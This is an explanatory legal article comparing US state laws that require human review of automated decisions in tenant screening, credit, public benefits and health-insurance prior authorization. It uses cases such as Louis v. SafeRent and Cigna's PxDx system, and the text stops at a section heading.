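# State Laws Requiring Human Review of Automated Decisions in Insurance, Housing, Credit and Benefits, and Their Use as Models for the Workplace

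## What human-review laws require and why states passed them

Human-review laws require a person to be involved in decisions that software would otherwise make, or mostly make, such as whether an insurer pays for an operation, a landlord accepts a tenant or a state agency stops a benefit. A growing number of US states have passed them since 2024, and some older state privacy acts contain a related right to refuse automated processing. Statutes often call the software automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning software that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other output used in a decision about a person. The organisation that uses it to make decisions is called the deployer, to distinguish it from the developer that built it.

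Such software screened Mary Louis, a Massachusetts renter, when she applied for an apartment in Malden in 2021. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covered about 69% of her rent. On 27 May the management company emailed her that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy, because her score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening firm, was too low. On 6 July she wrote back and offered references to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for 16 years. Four minutes later, a staff member replied that the company did not accept appeals and could not "override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". The complaint in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* (2022), the discrimination suit that Louis and others brought, quotes both of the company's emails.

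The landlord's staff said they could not overrule SafeRent's software, but SafeRent told the court that it only scored applicants and left the landlord to accept or refuse them. The judge refused to dismiss the claims on that ground, and SafeRent later agreed to pay more than $2.2 million without admitting fault, as Bedayn (2024) reported in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*.

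According to the complaint, property managers who bought the score received a number and an approve-or-deny label, but not the credit and eviction records behind them. One wrote that staff "do not know why they were denied", beyond the low score. If these allegations are right, a person was involved in the process but had neither the authority nor the information to change the result. The plaintiffs also say that landlords choose the minimum score in consultation with SafeRent, so a human decision did contribute to the refusal.

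Different states have adopted each of the following protections. A law could have required the manager to make the decision personally before sending the first email, or to reconsider it once Louis offered her references. It could have let Louis refuse the scoring when she applied. If the landlord had been a government body, the legislature could have given it an ongoing duty of supervision.

### Four forms of human involvement

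A mandatory human decision rule requires a qualified person to make every adverse decision before it takes effect. A decision is adverse if it denies, ends, reduces or materially worsens what someone sought or had. California adopted this kind of rule for health insurance in SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the table of state laws in WashU Law's *Data Privacy & Consumer Protection*. The law governs utilization review, an insurer's check of whether a treatment is medically necessary and so covered. Insurers may use software in that check, but only a licensed physician or another competent clinician may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1120* (2024), explains. The requirement applies without any request from the patient, who need not know that any software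 exists. It does not cover approvals, but insurers already have a reason to look for wrong approvals because they cost them money.

Review on request means that a person must reconsider a decision if the affected individual asks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses this approach. The software can issue a refusal before any human review, but the deployer must explain within thirty days what part the software played and how to seek review. If the individual asks, the deployer must offer, "to the extent commercially reasonable", reconsideration by someone with authority to change the result.

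This form of review puts the work on the person the decision went against. Monica Douglas, the second plaintiff against SafeRent, had an eviction on her record. She explained that the landlord had wanted the unit for a relative. She also had more than 26 years of good rental history with another landlord. The appeal she made on her own failed, and the management company accepted her only after a housing group, City Life/Vida Urbana, helped her write a second one. According to the complaint, she has paid her rent on time ever since.

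An opt-out lets a person insist, before a decision is made, that the deployer make it without the automated system. The Code of Virginia lets consumers opt out of profiling "in furtherance of decisions that produce legal or similarly significant effects". Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. WashU Law describes the right as common in state privacy acts, though often only for "solely automated decisions". Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, contrasts Colorado's rights, which begin after a bad outcome, with the opt-out in California's privacy regulations, which applies whatever the outcome. With an opt-out, Louis would have had to refuse the score in her application, before she had any reason to distrust it. Virginia's clause also only stops a use of data and sets no requirements for who decides afterwards, or how carefully.

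An agency oversight duty applies to government bodies whether or not anyone complains. In Montana, a human "in an appropriate responsible position" must review any AI recommendation or decision that could affect a person's rights, duties or privileges, and can reject or modify it (Montana Code Annotated, *Required review*, 2025). The bill's sponsor, Representative Braxton Mitchell, said that if a system finds someone ineligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, a worker has to check the rejection (Sagner, *Montana Lawmakers Move to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

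Montana's provision leaves unclear whether human review must happen before the benefit stops. New Hampshire's statute is narrower but stricter (New Hampshire General Court, 2024). It applies only to irreversible outcomes, but it requires a reviewer who knows the system's limitations to act before the outcome takes effect. Requiring review even when nobody complains matters most where people cannot easily challenge decisions, as in Michigan, where the unemployment system wrongly accused tens of thousands of claimants of fraud in the 2010s.

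| Form | Who acts | When | What the affected person must do | State example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory human decision | A qualified professional | Before an adverse decision takes effect | Nothing | California, health insurance |
| Review on request | A reviewer whom the deployer designates | After an adverse outcome | Learn of the right and ask | Colorado, from 2027 |
| Opt-out | The affected person first, then the deployer | Before the decision | Refuse the automated processing in advance | Virginia |
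| Agency oversight duty | A responsible official | Varies; Montana sets no moment | Nothing | Montana |

### The older law they build on

Two federal statutes from the 1970s already govern many refusals in credit and housing, mainly by requiring businesses to give people information. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports that one company compiles about a consumer and another uses, including tenant-screening reports. A business that refuses someone because of such a report must say so, name the company that supplied it, and explain the person's rights to get a free copy and dispute errors. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act goes further for credit, requiring lenders to give the specific reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. The regulation under the act bars lenders from saying only that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score.

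Neither statute requires a human reviewer. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act's dispute procedure, the reporting company must reinvestigate a disputed item, but the landlord does not have to reconsider the refusal. The email to Louis looked much like one of these federal notices. It attached the report, named the screening company and told her whom to call if any information was wrong. But Louis objected that the score left out her voucher and her rent record, and a right to correct wrong entries does little about omissions like these. Under Colorado's law, a lender whose federal notice also contains what the state requires does not have to send a second one, but that provision covers only notices.

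In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that due process requires a hearing before a state cuts off welfare. The recipient must get timely notice with reasons, and a chance to speak, present evidence and confront adverse witnesses. The decision-maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the decision under review, and must give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing. The Court worried that an eligible person cut off by mistake would have nothing to live on during the appeal. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it declined to require a full hearing before disability benefits stop. Courts now decide how much process is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the value of more procedure, and the burden on the government.

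Due process binds only government, so Louis's landlord did not owe her a hearing. But *Goldberg* is probably the closest American forerunner of meaningful human review, which means review by someone with the authority, training, evidence and independence to change the result. Colorado's definition includes several of the same elements, such as the power to override and attention to primary evidence, and applies them to private companies without requiring a hearing.

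Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Virginia's phrase "legal or similarly significant effects" is close to the European wording.

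Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision may fall outside it if a clerk clicks "confirm". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding. That reasoning would have made it much harder for SafeRent to argue that the landlord made the decision.

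### Catching errors and keeping someone answerable

Lawmakers give two reasons for also requiring human review. One is that people will catch software's mistakes. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote SB 1120, pointed to reports of tools "inaccurately denying" requests for care and warned that wrongful denials can cause serious harm and even death. The committee's analysis gives an example of a mistake a doctor would spot. A hospital trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were at greatest risk, and one of the most accurate models recommended treating asthmatics as outpatients. In the data, asthmatics died less often than other patients because hospitals, knowing the danger, gave them more care.

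The other reason is that somebody should have to answer for the decision. Senator Josh Becker said in a statement on the bill that AI "should not be the final say" on a patient's care, an objection that would stand even if the algorithm were usually right. SB 1248, a 2026 California bill, was more explicit. It would have authorised state agencies to use automated systems for licensing and benefits, and its findings say that speed must not come at the expense of the "principle that government remains accountable to the people it serves". LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026) records that the bill stalled in committee on 14 May.

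A law can aim both to catch errors and to keep someone answerable for decisions, but the two aims call for different designs. To catch errors, reviewers need expertise, evidence and time, and the law should direct their effort to where mistakes are most common. Checking a sample may do more good than hurriedly reviewing every decision. To keep someone answerable, the law must give an identifiable person the power to overturn the result and a duty to explain it in every case, including the many where review changes nothing. A rule that requires only a named reviewer can fail badly at catching errors, as critics said happened at the insurer Cigna when its doctors signed off on denials in bulk.

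The SafeRent settlement has the opposite gap, because none of its reported terms requires a landlord to consider references from an applicant who appeals a refusal. According to Bedayn, SafeRent may not include its score in reports on applicants who use housing vouchers, and an outside party must validate any new score it plans to use. These terms probably prevent more wrong refusals than appeals like Louis's could.

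These bills pass easily, perhaps because their two aims appeal to different people. SB 1120 cleared the California Senate 37–0. Colorado's law passed the state House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Three insurance trade associations opposed SB 1120, but only over its requirement that a clinician give final approval to decisions involving AI, which they wanted the legislature to remove.

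### Statutes, rules and guidance

The legal force of a requirement depends on whether it appears in a statute, an agency rule or guidance. A statute is passed by the legislature and binds everyone it covers. An agency rule also has the force of law, but only within the authority a statute gives the agency, and a court can strike down a rule that exceeds it. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law. It creates no duty of its own, but a company that ignores it risks an investigation. The regulator can usually withdraw guidance far more easily than a rule.

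Colorado uses all three. The statute creates the right to review, and the state's Attorney General must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 to clarify how it works. According to Morrison Foerster, the Attorney General may also issue guidance on key terms, including "materially influence", which determines which uses of software the law covers. In insurance, much of the early activity was guidance alone. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state regulators, issued a text on AI in December 2023. According to the California committee, the association used it to call for good governance and remind insurers that existing insurance law still applies to decisions they make with AI.

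A signed statute binds nobody until its effective date, and several have been repealed before then. Colorado repealed and replaced its 2024 AI act weeks before it was due to take effect. New York twice repealed human-review requirements for government agencies before they bound any agency. *New York's LOADinG Act*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of the law, reports that the state enacted the requirements in December 2024, repealed them in February 2025, enacted a partial version that December and repealed it in February 2026. A survey of state laws from January 2025 or January 2026 would have listed New York as having such requirements and been out of date by March.

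## Which decisions the law covers

A drafter first has to decide how much software must contribute to a decision before any duty applies. After Mary Louis was turned down, the landlord and SafeRent each said the other had made the decision. A law's definitions determine whether it covers a refusal like that. If they are too narrow, the applicant gets no notice, explanation or review, and if they are too broad, a landlord has to send notices even for using a spreadsheet.

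### Four tests, from narrow to broad

Under the narrowest test, common in state privacy acts, people can opt out only of decisions that are "solely automated". The test is easy to apply because it depends only on whether a person took part. Read literally, though, it has the same loophole as Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, since a single click by a person is enough to exempt a decision.

Colorado narrowed that gap under its older privacy act. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* sort automated processing into three levels. Solely automated processing involves no human review or intervention. In human reviewed processing, a person looks at the output but does not give it meaningful consideration. In human involved processing, a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and has the authority to change the result. A company may turn down an opt-out request only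 at the human involved level, so a consumer can still opt out when a clerk merely clicks "confirm". At all three levels, the rules also require a company to assess profiling that carries a foreseeable risk of harm, such as unfair treatment.

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only if the software will "substantially replace" human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that this means using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the power to reach a different result. If any of these requirements isn't met, the decision counts as made without human involvement.

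California's regulator first proposed a wider definition that also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision. Several commenters complained that the draft could apply to spreadsheets, calculators and databases, according to the National Law Review, and the final version covers much less. Colorado addressed the same concern in its 2026 law, which exempts calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning, but keeps the general threshold low.

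Some health insurance laws, including Nebraska's, prohibit insurers from making an algorithm the "sole basis" for denying care, whereas the privacy tests determine when other duties begin. The prohibition concerns the grounds for a decision rather than who took part in it, so if a doctor signs a denial without opening the patient's file, the algorithm is still the sole basis. However, any second ground may be enough to avoid the prohibition. If the doctor also glances at a diagnosis code, the insurer can argue that the algorithm was no longer the sole basis, and the phrase alone does not establish how much weight the other ground must carry.

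Colorado's 2026 law has the broadest test of the four. It applies when software is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, even if a person makes the final decision. A consequential decision is one that affects access to, or the terms of, something important such as housing or a job. To materially influence a decision, the software's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must affect the outcome. The definition lists ways an output can do that, including "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", and excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses".

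CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, told the state that this threshold is "significantly lower" than California's and asked for rules to tighten it. The description is fair, but the tests also differ in kind. California's depends on how well the human did the review, whereas Colorado's depends on whether the output affected the decision. A diligent reviewer who lets a score tip a close case has met California's standard for human involvement, but the score has still affected the outcome under Colorado's test.

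### Colorado's presumption of material influence

An applicant can rarely prove that a score affected the outcome, because the evidence is in the deployer's files and the reviewer's head. Rules from Colorado's Attorney General therefore presume that the score influenced the decision unless the deployer proves otherwise. The rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, are not yet final, and a court has paused enforcement during a lawsuit by the AI company xAI.

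Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the adopted text of Rule 6.2. An output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" or the like about a person and is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". If a recruiter saw a match score before or during that process, the state presumes that the score materially influenced the decision.

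To rebut the presumption, the deployer needs evidence of how the person decided. According to Staney, the rules count these facts in the deployer's favour:

- The decision-maker independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output.
- The decision-maker had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- The decision-maker had the authority to conduct that review.
- The decision-maker had expertise in the subject.
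- The deployer "made a decision that was not consistent with the ADMT output".

Rule 6.3 gives a hiring example in which a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score during the decision, but the manager can probably rebut it by producing evidence of the review. If the manager hires the top name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else, the manager cannot rebut the presumption. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, warns employers that saying a human made the final call is not enough.

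The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argued that the presumption in the October draft punishes good reviewers. Under that draft, the presumption applied only if the output was also "consistent with the outcome". In the Chamber's letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption would apply even if a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion as the tool for entirely separate reasons. Crenshaw said that this "penalizes accuracy" and removes a business's incentive to pay for human review.

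The objection was reasonable given the draft, but the adopted rule seems to have changed on this point. The reviewer's agreement with the tool was a condition in August too, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The conditions Staney quotes from the adopted text do not include agreement, and the hiring example relies only on the manager having seen the score. If the condition has gone, the presumption initially applies whether reviewers agree with the tool or overrule it. It would then be wider than the one the Chamber opposed, though it would no longer single out agreement.

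Suppose a reviewer reads a rental file, finds a forged pay slip and refuses the applicant, whose score was also low. A note about the pay slip, written at the time, would show independent review of substantial information. The landlord could also show that the reviewer had time, authority and relevant experience. Only the last item on the list, a decision that went against the output, would be missing. The Chamber's complaint still has some merit on this item, because a reviewer who rightly agrees with an accurate tool cannot supply such evidence. If the Attorney General gave the item heavy weight, a deployer might want a few overrides on file just for show, but it should do little harm as one item among several.

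A reviewer who saw the score before reading the file may not know how much it influenced what they noticed, so their own account is weaker evidence than it looks. A deployer can avoid this problem by having the reviewer record a judgment before seeing the score.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Crenshaw proposed turning the rebuttal factors, such as authority and independent review, into the test itself. The same facts would matter, but the state would have to prove that a review was not meaningful, using records that the deployer holds and may never have made. The August draft had offered two sets of rebuttal factors. The department had already chosen the second, which Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, judged easier for companies to satisfy, and Crenshaw's letter thanked the department for that choice.

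If a deployer fails to rebut the presumption, the law covers its tool, and the deployer must give notice, explain adverse outcomes and offer review. Failing to rebut is not itself a violation. Some deployers will probably find it cheaper to accept these duties than to document every decision well enough to escape them, which is good for applicants.

### One rental application under each test

Suppose a landlord buys a tenant-screening score for an applicant, and it comes back as 540 with a recommendation to decline. The file also holds pay slips, a housing voucher and a reference from a previous landlord. The landlord refuses the applicant in one of four ways:

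- The software sends the refusal and nobody opens the application.
- A clerk sees the recommendation, clicks "confirm" and reads nothing else.
- A clerk who understands the score and can overrule it reads the whole file, then refuses.
- The owner has set a policy of accepting nobody below 600, and the software applies it.

The table assumes that each law covers the landlord and that a state has extended the "sole basis" wording from health insurance to housing.

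| Test | Automatic rejection | Clerk confirms the score | Clerk reads the whole file | Fixed cut-off set by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Solely automated", read literally | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, unless a clerk sends the refusal |
| Colorado Privacy Act rules | Opt-out applies | Opt-out applies | Landlord may decline the opt-out | Opt-out applies |
| California, "substantially replace" | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
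| "Sole basis" | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Colorado 2026, "materially influence" | Covered | Covered | Presumed covered, but the landlord can rebut | Covered on the statute's wording; the October draft allowed a rebuttal |

Every test covers the automatic rejection. The refusal meets the definition in Colorado's statute directly, because the score was the only factor and determined the outcome. Colorado's presumption, as Staney quotes it, is therefore unnecessary, and it would not apply anyway because nobody at the landlord's office reviewed the output.

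The tests give different results when the clerk clicks "confirm". The applicant gets the same refusal for the same reason, but under a literal "solely automated" test the landlord no longer has any duties under the law. One employee could confirm two hundred refusals in a morning and take all of them outside the law. Such a test can be worse than no test, because it rewards the landlord for adding a person who does nothing useful. The other tests would all still cover the refusal. California's would because the clerk has not analysed the score along with other relevant information, and Colorado's would because there was no independent review.

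California's test has a milder version of the same problem. The landlord judges whether its own clerks meet the three parts, and if it decides that they do, the applicant never receives a notice that might prompt a challenge. Most of the British employers that the data protection regulator examined appear to have made this judgment wrongly. They thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested otherwise, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. Colorado instead presumes that its law applies, so a landlord without records is covered.

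When the clerk reads the whole file, the result in Colorado depends on why the clerk refused. If the forged pay slip was enough to justify the refusal, the score did not affect the outcome, and the landlord should be able to rebut the presumption. If the clerk found the file acceptable but refused because a score of 540 seemed too low, the statute's definition covers the decision because the score affected the outcome, no matter how carefully the clerk read the file. California's regulations would not apply in either case.

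The fixed cut-off is the hardest of the four. The owner can say that people made the decision when they chose 600, and that the software only compared two numbers. Crenshaw made this argument for the Chamber, asking Colorado to exempt threshold checks and "if-then" rules because such tools exercise no discretion. The October draft stopped short of an exemption but let a deployer rebut the presumption by showing that it applied a hard cut-off consistently. Staney's list of rebuttal evidence from the adopted rules does not include cut-offs, so a landlord would need to check the final text before relying on one.

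The Chamber's argument works for some cut-offs but not others. If a landlord requires income of at least three times the rent, people made the whole rule, and an applicant can check the arithmetic. If the landlord requires a screening score of at least 600, people chose the cut-off, but a model determined how much an old debt counts against years of paid rent. That weighing is the part of the decision most likely to need review. A drafter who wants to exempt cut-offs could limit the exemption to those based on facts the applicant can see and verify, and exclude those based on any number a model produces.

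### Subject areas and outcomes

A coverage test applies only to decisions on the subjects a law lists. California and Colorado both cover lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. Colorado also covers insurance (including underwriting, pricing, coverage and claims), essential government services and public benefits. California's ADMT regulations do not cover an insurer's use of software to refuse a home policy. SB 1120 does not cover it either, because it governs only decisions about medical necessity.

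Colorado's law may not cover state agencies that make decisions about public benefits. It lists "eligibility and renewal determinations" among the decisions it covers, but it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado". That definition more clearly includes a contractor that runs an eligibility system than the state agency that hired it. A law meant to bind agencies would be clearer if it named them.

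Colorado's older privacy rules cover insurance and also criminal justice, which neither of the newer laws includes, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Profiling Opt-Out Transparency*. The 2026 law expressly counts employees and job applicants as consumers, but its employment category covers only work that creates or may create "an employer-employee relationship", so it probably leaves out independent contractors.

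The two newer laws also differ on which outcomes count. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's regulations concern the "provision or denial" of a service. Colorado's law also covers prices and terms if they are bad enough to limit or effectively deny access. Suppose the landlord accepts the applicant with the score of 540 but demands a deposit of four months' rent. That could count as an adverse outcome under Colorado's law, but under California's wording the landlord can say that it provided the housing.

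California's regulations also apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds in the state's privacy act: annual revenue of roughly $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. Many landlords meet none. Colorado's law has no minimum size and also covers nonprofits.

### Carve-outs for fraud prevention and clerical tools

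Colorado excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention" from its definition of a consequential decision. This exclusion may remove human review as well as disclosure. There is good reason to limit disclosure, since a detailed explanation of a fraud flag could teach a fraudster how to avoid the next one, but the law already has a separate exemption for disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud programmes.

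The clause also mentions identity verification, monitoring and "reporting controls required under state or federal law". It is unclear whether "required under state or federal law" limits the whole exemption or only the controls. If it limits only the controls, an insurer that refuses a claim because software flagged it as suspicious could say that the law does not apply. So could a contractor running a system like the one behind Michigan's false fraud accusations. People wrongly accused of fraud especially need a person to look at the evidence. A better clause would exempt fraud detection but still require human review of any denial that results from it.

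The law exempts clerical tools in two overlapping ways. Software used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review is not ADMT. A second clause removes such uses from the definition of a consequential decision, but only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result. The exemptions plainly cover a tool that sorts applications by date, but not one that sorts them by predicted reliability.

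Summaries are harder to classify. Suppose the landlord's software condenses a forty-page rental file into one page and leaves out the previous landlord's reference. The software hasn't scored the applicant or recommended a decision, but the applicant now looks weaker to the clerk. The first exemption probably puts the software outside the law, even if the omission decides the case. A drafter could limit the exemption for summaries to cases where the decision-maker also opens the original documents.

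## Health insurance laws that require a clinician to decide

More than a dozen states now regulate how health insurers use AI in coverage decisions, and seven of them passed their laws in 2026, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Most of these laws require a clinician to make the decision, but they differ in how much the clinician has to do. That difference matters because insurers were already paying doctors to sign denials before any of these laws existed.

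### How a request moves through an insurer

Prior authorization starts when a doctor asks an insurer to agree to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) sets out the steps. The doctor's office fills in a standard form of no more than two pages, attaches medical notes and sends it to a utilization review agent, which reviews it for the insurer. The agent compares the request with written clinical criteria, which it must publish. Once the agent has all the necessary information, it has seven days to answer an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. If it misses the deadline, the request counts as approved. After a denial, the doctor can discuss the case with the reviewer and can appeal to a physician who was not directly involved in the first decision.

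Software can do part of the work at each stage. Before the doctor submits a request, a program can determine whether a drug needs authorization, and Washington requires insurers to automate that step. Once the request arrives, software can check whether it is complete and meets the criteria, and approve it if so. It can also pass the request to a clinician with a recommendation to deny. After treatment, similar software can review the bill and recommend that the insurer refuse it or pay for a cheaper service. A law that covers only prior authorization does not apply to that review.

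Insurers receive many requests and have little time for each. Washington allows them three days for an ordinary electronic request and one day for an expedited one. Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored the state's AI law, acknowledged that insurers can be "slammed" with requests (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall prior authorization bill heard in House committee*, 2026). Short deadlines reduce patients' waits, but they also give insurers a reason to rely more on software.

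### Cigna and UnitedHealth

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", a system Cigna used to check bills for treatment that patients had already received. It compared each billed procedure with the diagnoses for which Cigna considered that procedure acceptable. If they did not match, a Cigna doctor could sign many denials at once without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

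Cigna disputed the report, saying that the checks happened after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It also said that the system only matched codes and did not use AI. Patients brought a class action in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of it to continue.

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with earlier ones. The estates of two patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment to stop paying for care, and that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. UnitedHealth said that the tool guided care and did not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The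 judge allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed because UnitedHealth had told patients in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Neither court had decided at that stage whether the denials were wrong.

State law would not have governed most uses of nH Predict, since the patients had private Medicare plans, which federal rules govern. PxDx is a better test case for someone drafting a state law. It processed bills rather than requests for prior authorization, Cigna says it was not AI, and a licensed doctor signed the denials. A statute that only requires a doctor's signature before an AI system refuses prior authorization would therefore not have stopped them.

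### California's SB 1120, clause by clause

SB 1120 amends two parallel provisions, one for health plans and one for health insurers. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) reproduces the health plan provision in full. Under that provision, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may deny or modify a request because the care is not medically necessary.

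That limit is older than SB 1120. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), the 2024 bill added the part on software. The older clause says that no other "individual" may deny care, so an insurer could have argued that it did not apply to a computer. SB 1120 closes that gap by providing that the tool itself may not "deny, delay, or modify" care, even if medical necessity is only part of the reason.

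The ban applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer cannot avoid it by showing that its system only matches codes. It also covers reviews before, during and after treatment. The law would therefore cover a system like PxDx.

SB 1120 then tells the clinician what to look at. The clinician must review and consider three things:

- the recommendation of the doctor who asked for the treatment
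- the patient's medical or other clinical history, "as applicable"
- the patient's individual clinical circumstances

This is probably the most useful clause in the statute. A doctor who signs a denial without opening the file has not considered the patient's history, even if the doctor is licensed and competent and has the final say. But the insurer does not have to keep any record of what the doctor considered, so a regulator would need other evidence to prove a breach.

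The software itself must use similar evidence about the individual and may not base its output "solely on a group dataset". This presumably means that the output must also reflect facts about the patient, since every predictive model learns from other patients and the clause cannot prohibit that. The clause does not specify how many facts are needed, so an insurer could claim that a tool using only a patient's age and diagnosis complies.

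The insurer must also describe the tool's use and oversight in written policies, let regulators inspect the tool, review its performance periodically and use patient data only for its stated purpose. The tool must not discriminate unlawfully, replace clinicians' decisions, or "directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee". The law firm Reed Smith (2024) calls the law "both prescriptive and vague", and the clause on harm fits that description. A tool indirectly causes harm if it wrongly recommends a denial and a careful doctor agrees, and no insurer can promise that this will never happen.

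The statute is also unclear about whether software may approve care. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to a clinician, which on its own would stop software from approving care as medically necessary. But the same sentence refers to the older clause, which covers only denials and modifications. Most readers would conclude that software may approve care, though a drafter should say so explicitly, as Washington did.

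The word "delay" raises a similar difficulty, since sending a request to a person takes longer than letting a program approve it. The statute limits how long this can take. A plan must decide within five business days of receiving the information it needs, or within 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health.

When a plan denies a request, it must clearly explain to the patient its reasons and the criteria it used. Its letter to the patient's doctor must also include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can then call that person to dispute the denial. This may make reviewers more careful, because a reviewer who hadn't read the file would have to defend the decision over the phone.

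The Department of Insurance's May 2025 guidance sorts the law into prohibited and required practices. It adds that a federal rule against discrimination in health care covers these tools. It repeats that a competent clinician must decide, but leaves out the three things the clinician must consider. An insurer that used the guidance as its checklist could miss that requirement, which is the clause most likely to prevent clinicians from signing off rapidly.

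### Independent judgment in Arizona and Utah

Arizona's law sets requirements for the reviewer and does not mention AI. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) says that "the medical director shall individually review the denial" before an insurer denies a claim or a prior authorization request for reasons of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

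An earlier version of the bill explicitly banned AI denials, according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* presents the final version as a law on AI too. That is reasonable, since its phrase "any other source" includes an AI model. The phrase also includes a code-matching program, a contractor's report and a colleague's note, so applying the law doesn't require deciding what counts as AI.

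The word "individually" would have mattered at Cigna, because a doctor who signs fifty denials with one click has not reviewed any of them individually. The weak point is the phrase "the medical director"; "a physician" would have been safer. If a large insurer has only one medical director, that person would have to review every medical-necessity denial in the state and would be under great pressure to hurry.

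Utah borrows Arizona's language but adds an exception. Under the Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026), the person who refuses a request must know about the patient's condition or consult a specialist who does. A reviewer who knows about the condition must use independent medical judgment. One who consults a specialist instead is exempt from that duty but still must not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

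The clause on first decisions also refers only to "an individual", whereas the clause on appeals requires a physician, or a pharmacist if the dispute concerns a drug. Unless other Utah law requires otherwise, someone without a medical licence could make the first refusal.

Utah's law mentions AI only in its disclosure duties. An insurer that uses AI to review requests must tell the state, its network of doctors and its members, and post a notice online. It must also publish its numbers of approvals, denials and appeals, and how the appeals ended. Arizona's act requires none of this. It does not mention AI, so it also gives the state's regulator no specific powers to inspect the software.

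### Bans on denial by software in Texas and Maryland

Texas legislators considered three limits on automated denials in one session. *S.B. No. 815* originally would have barred insurers' review agents from using AI as "the sole basis" of a denial. A Senate committee's version barred automated systems even from suggesting a denial or "assist[ing] in making" one. The final text, which passed the Senate 30–0 and the House 116–13, prohibits agents from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination".

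The meaning of "partly" is uncertain. If software recommends denial and a physician reads the record, weighs the recommendation and agrees, the software could be said to have partly made the decision. But the legislature removed the words that would have banned suggestions, which implies that it wanted to allow them. An insurer could avoid the risk by not showing its physicians recommendations to deny. Texas expressly allows software for administrative support and fraud detection, and the insurance commissioner may inspect an agent's systems at any time.

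Maryland's HB 820 copies much of California's law. The House text of the Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2025) says that software "may not deny, delay or modify health care services", while California's ban is limited to decisions about medical necessity. Maryland's evidence rule is looser than California's because the tool can rely on any one of the patient's history, the doctor's account of the case or other clinical records. Insurers must review the tool's performance every quarter and disclose in their quarterly reports on denials whether they used AI or other software. A second Maryland law, HB 1563, lets the insurance commissioner investigate significant increases in denials, according to RISE Health.

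### Laws that combine a clinician with limits on AI
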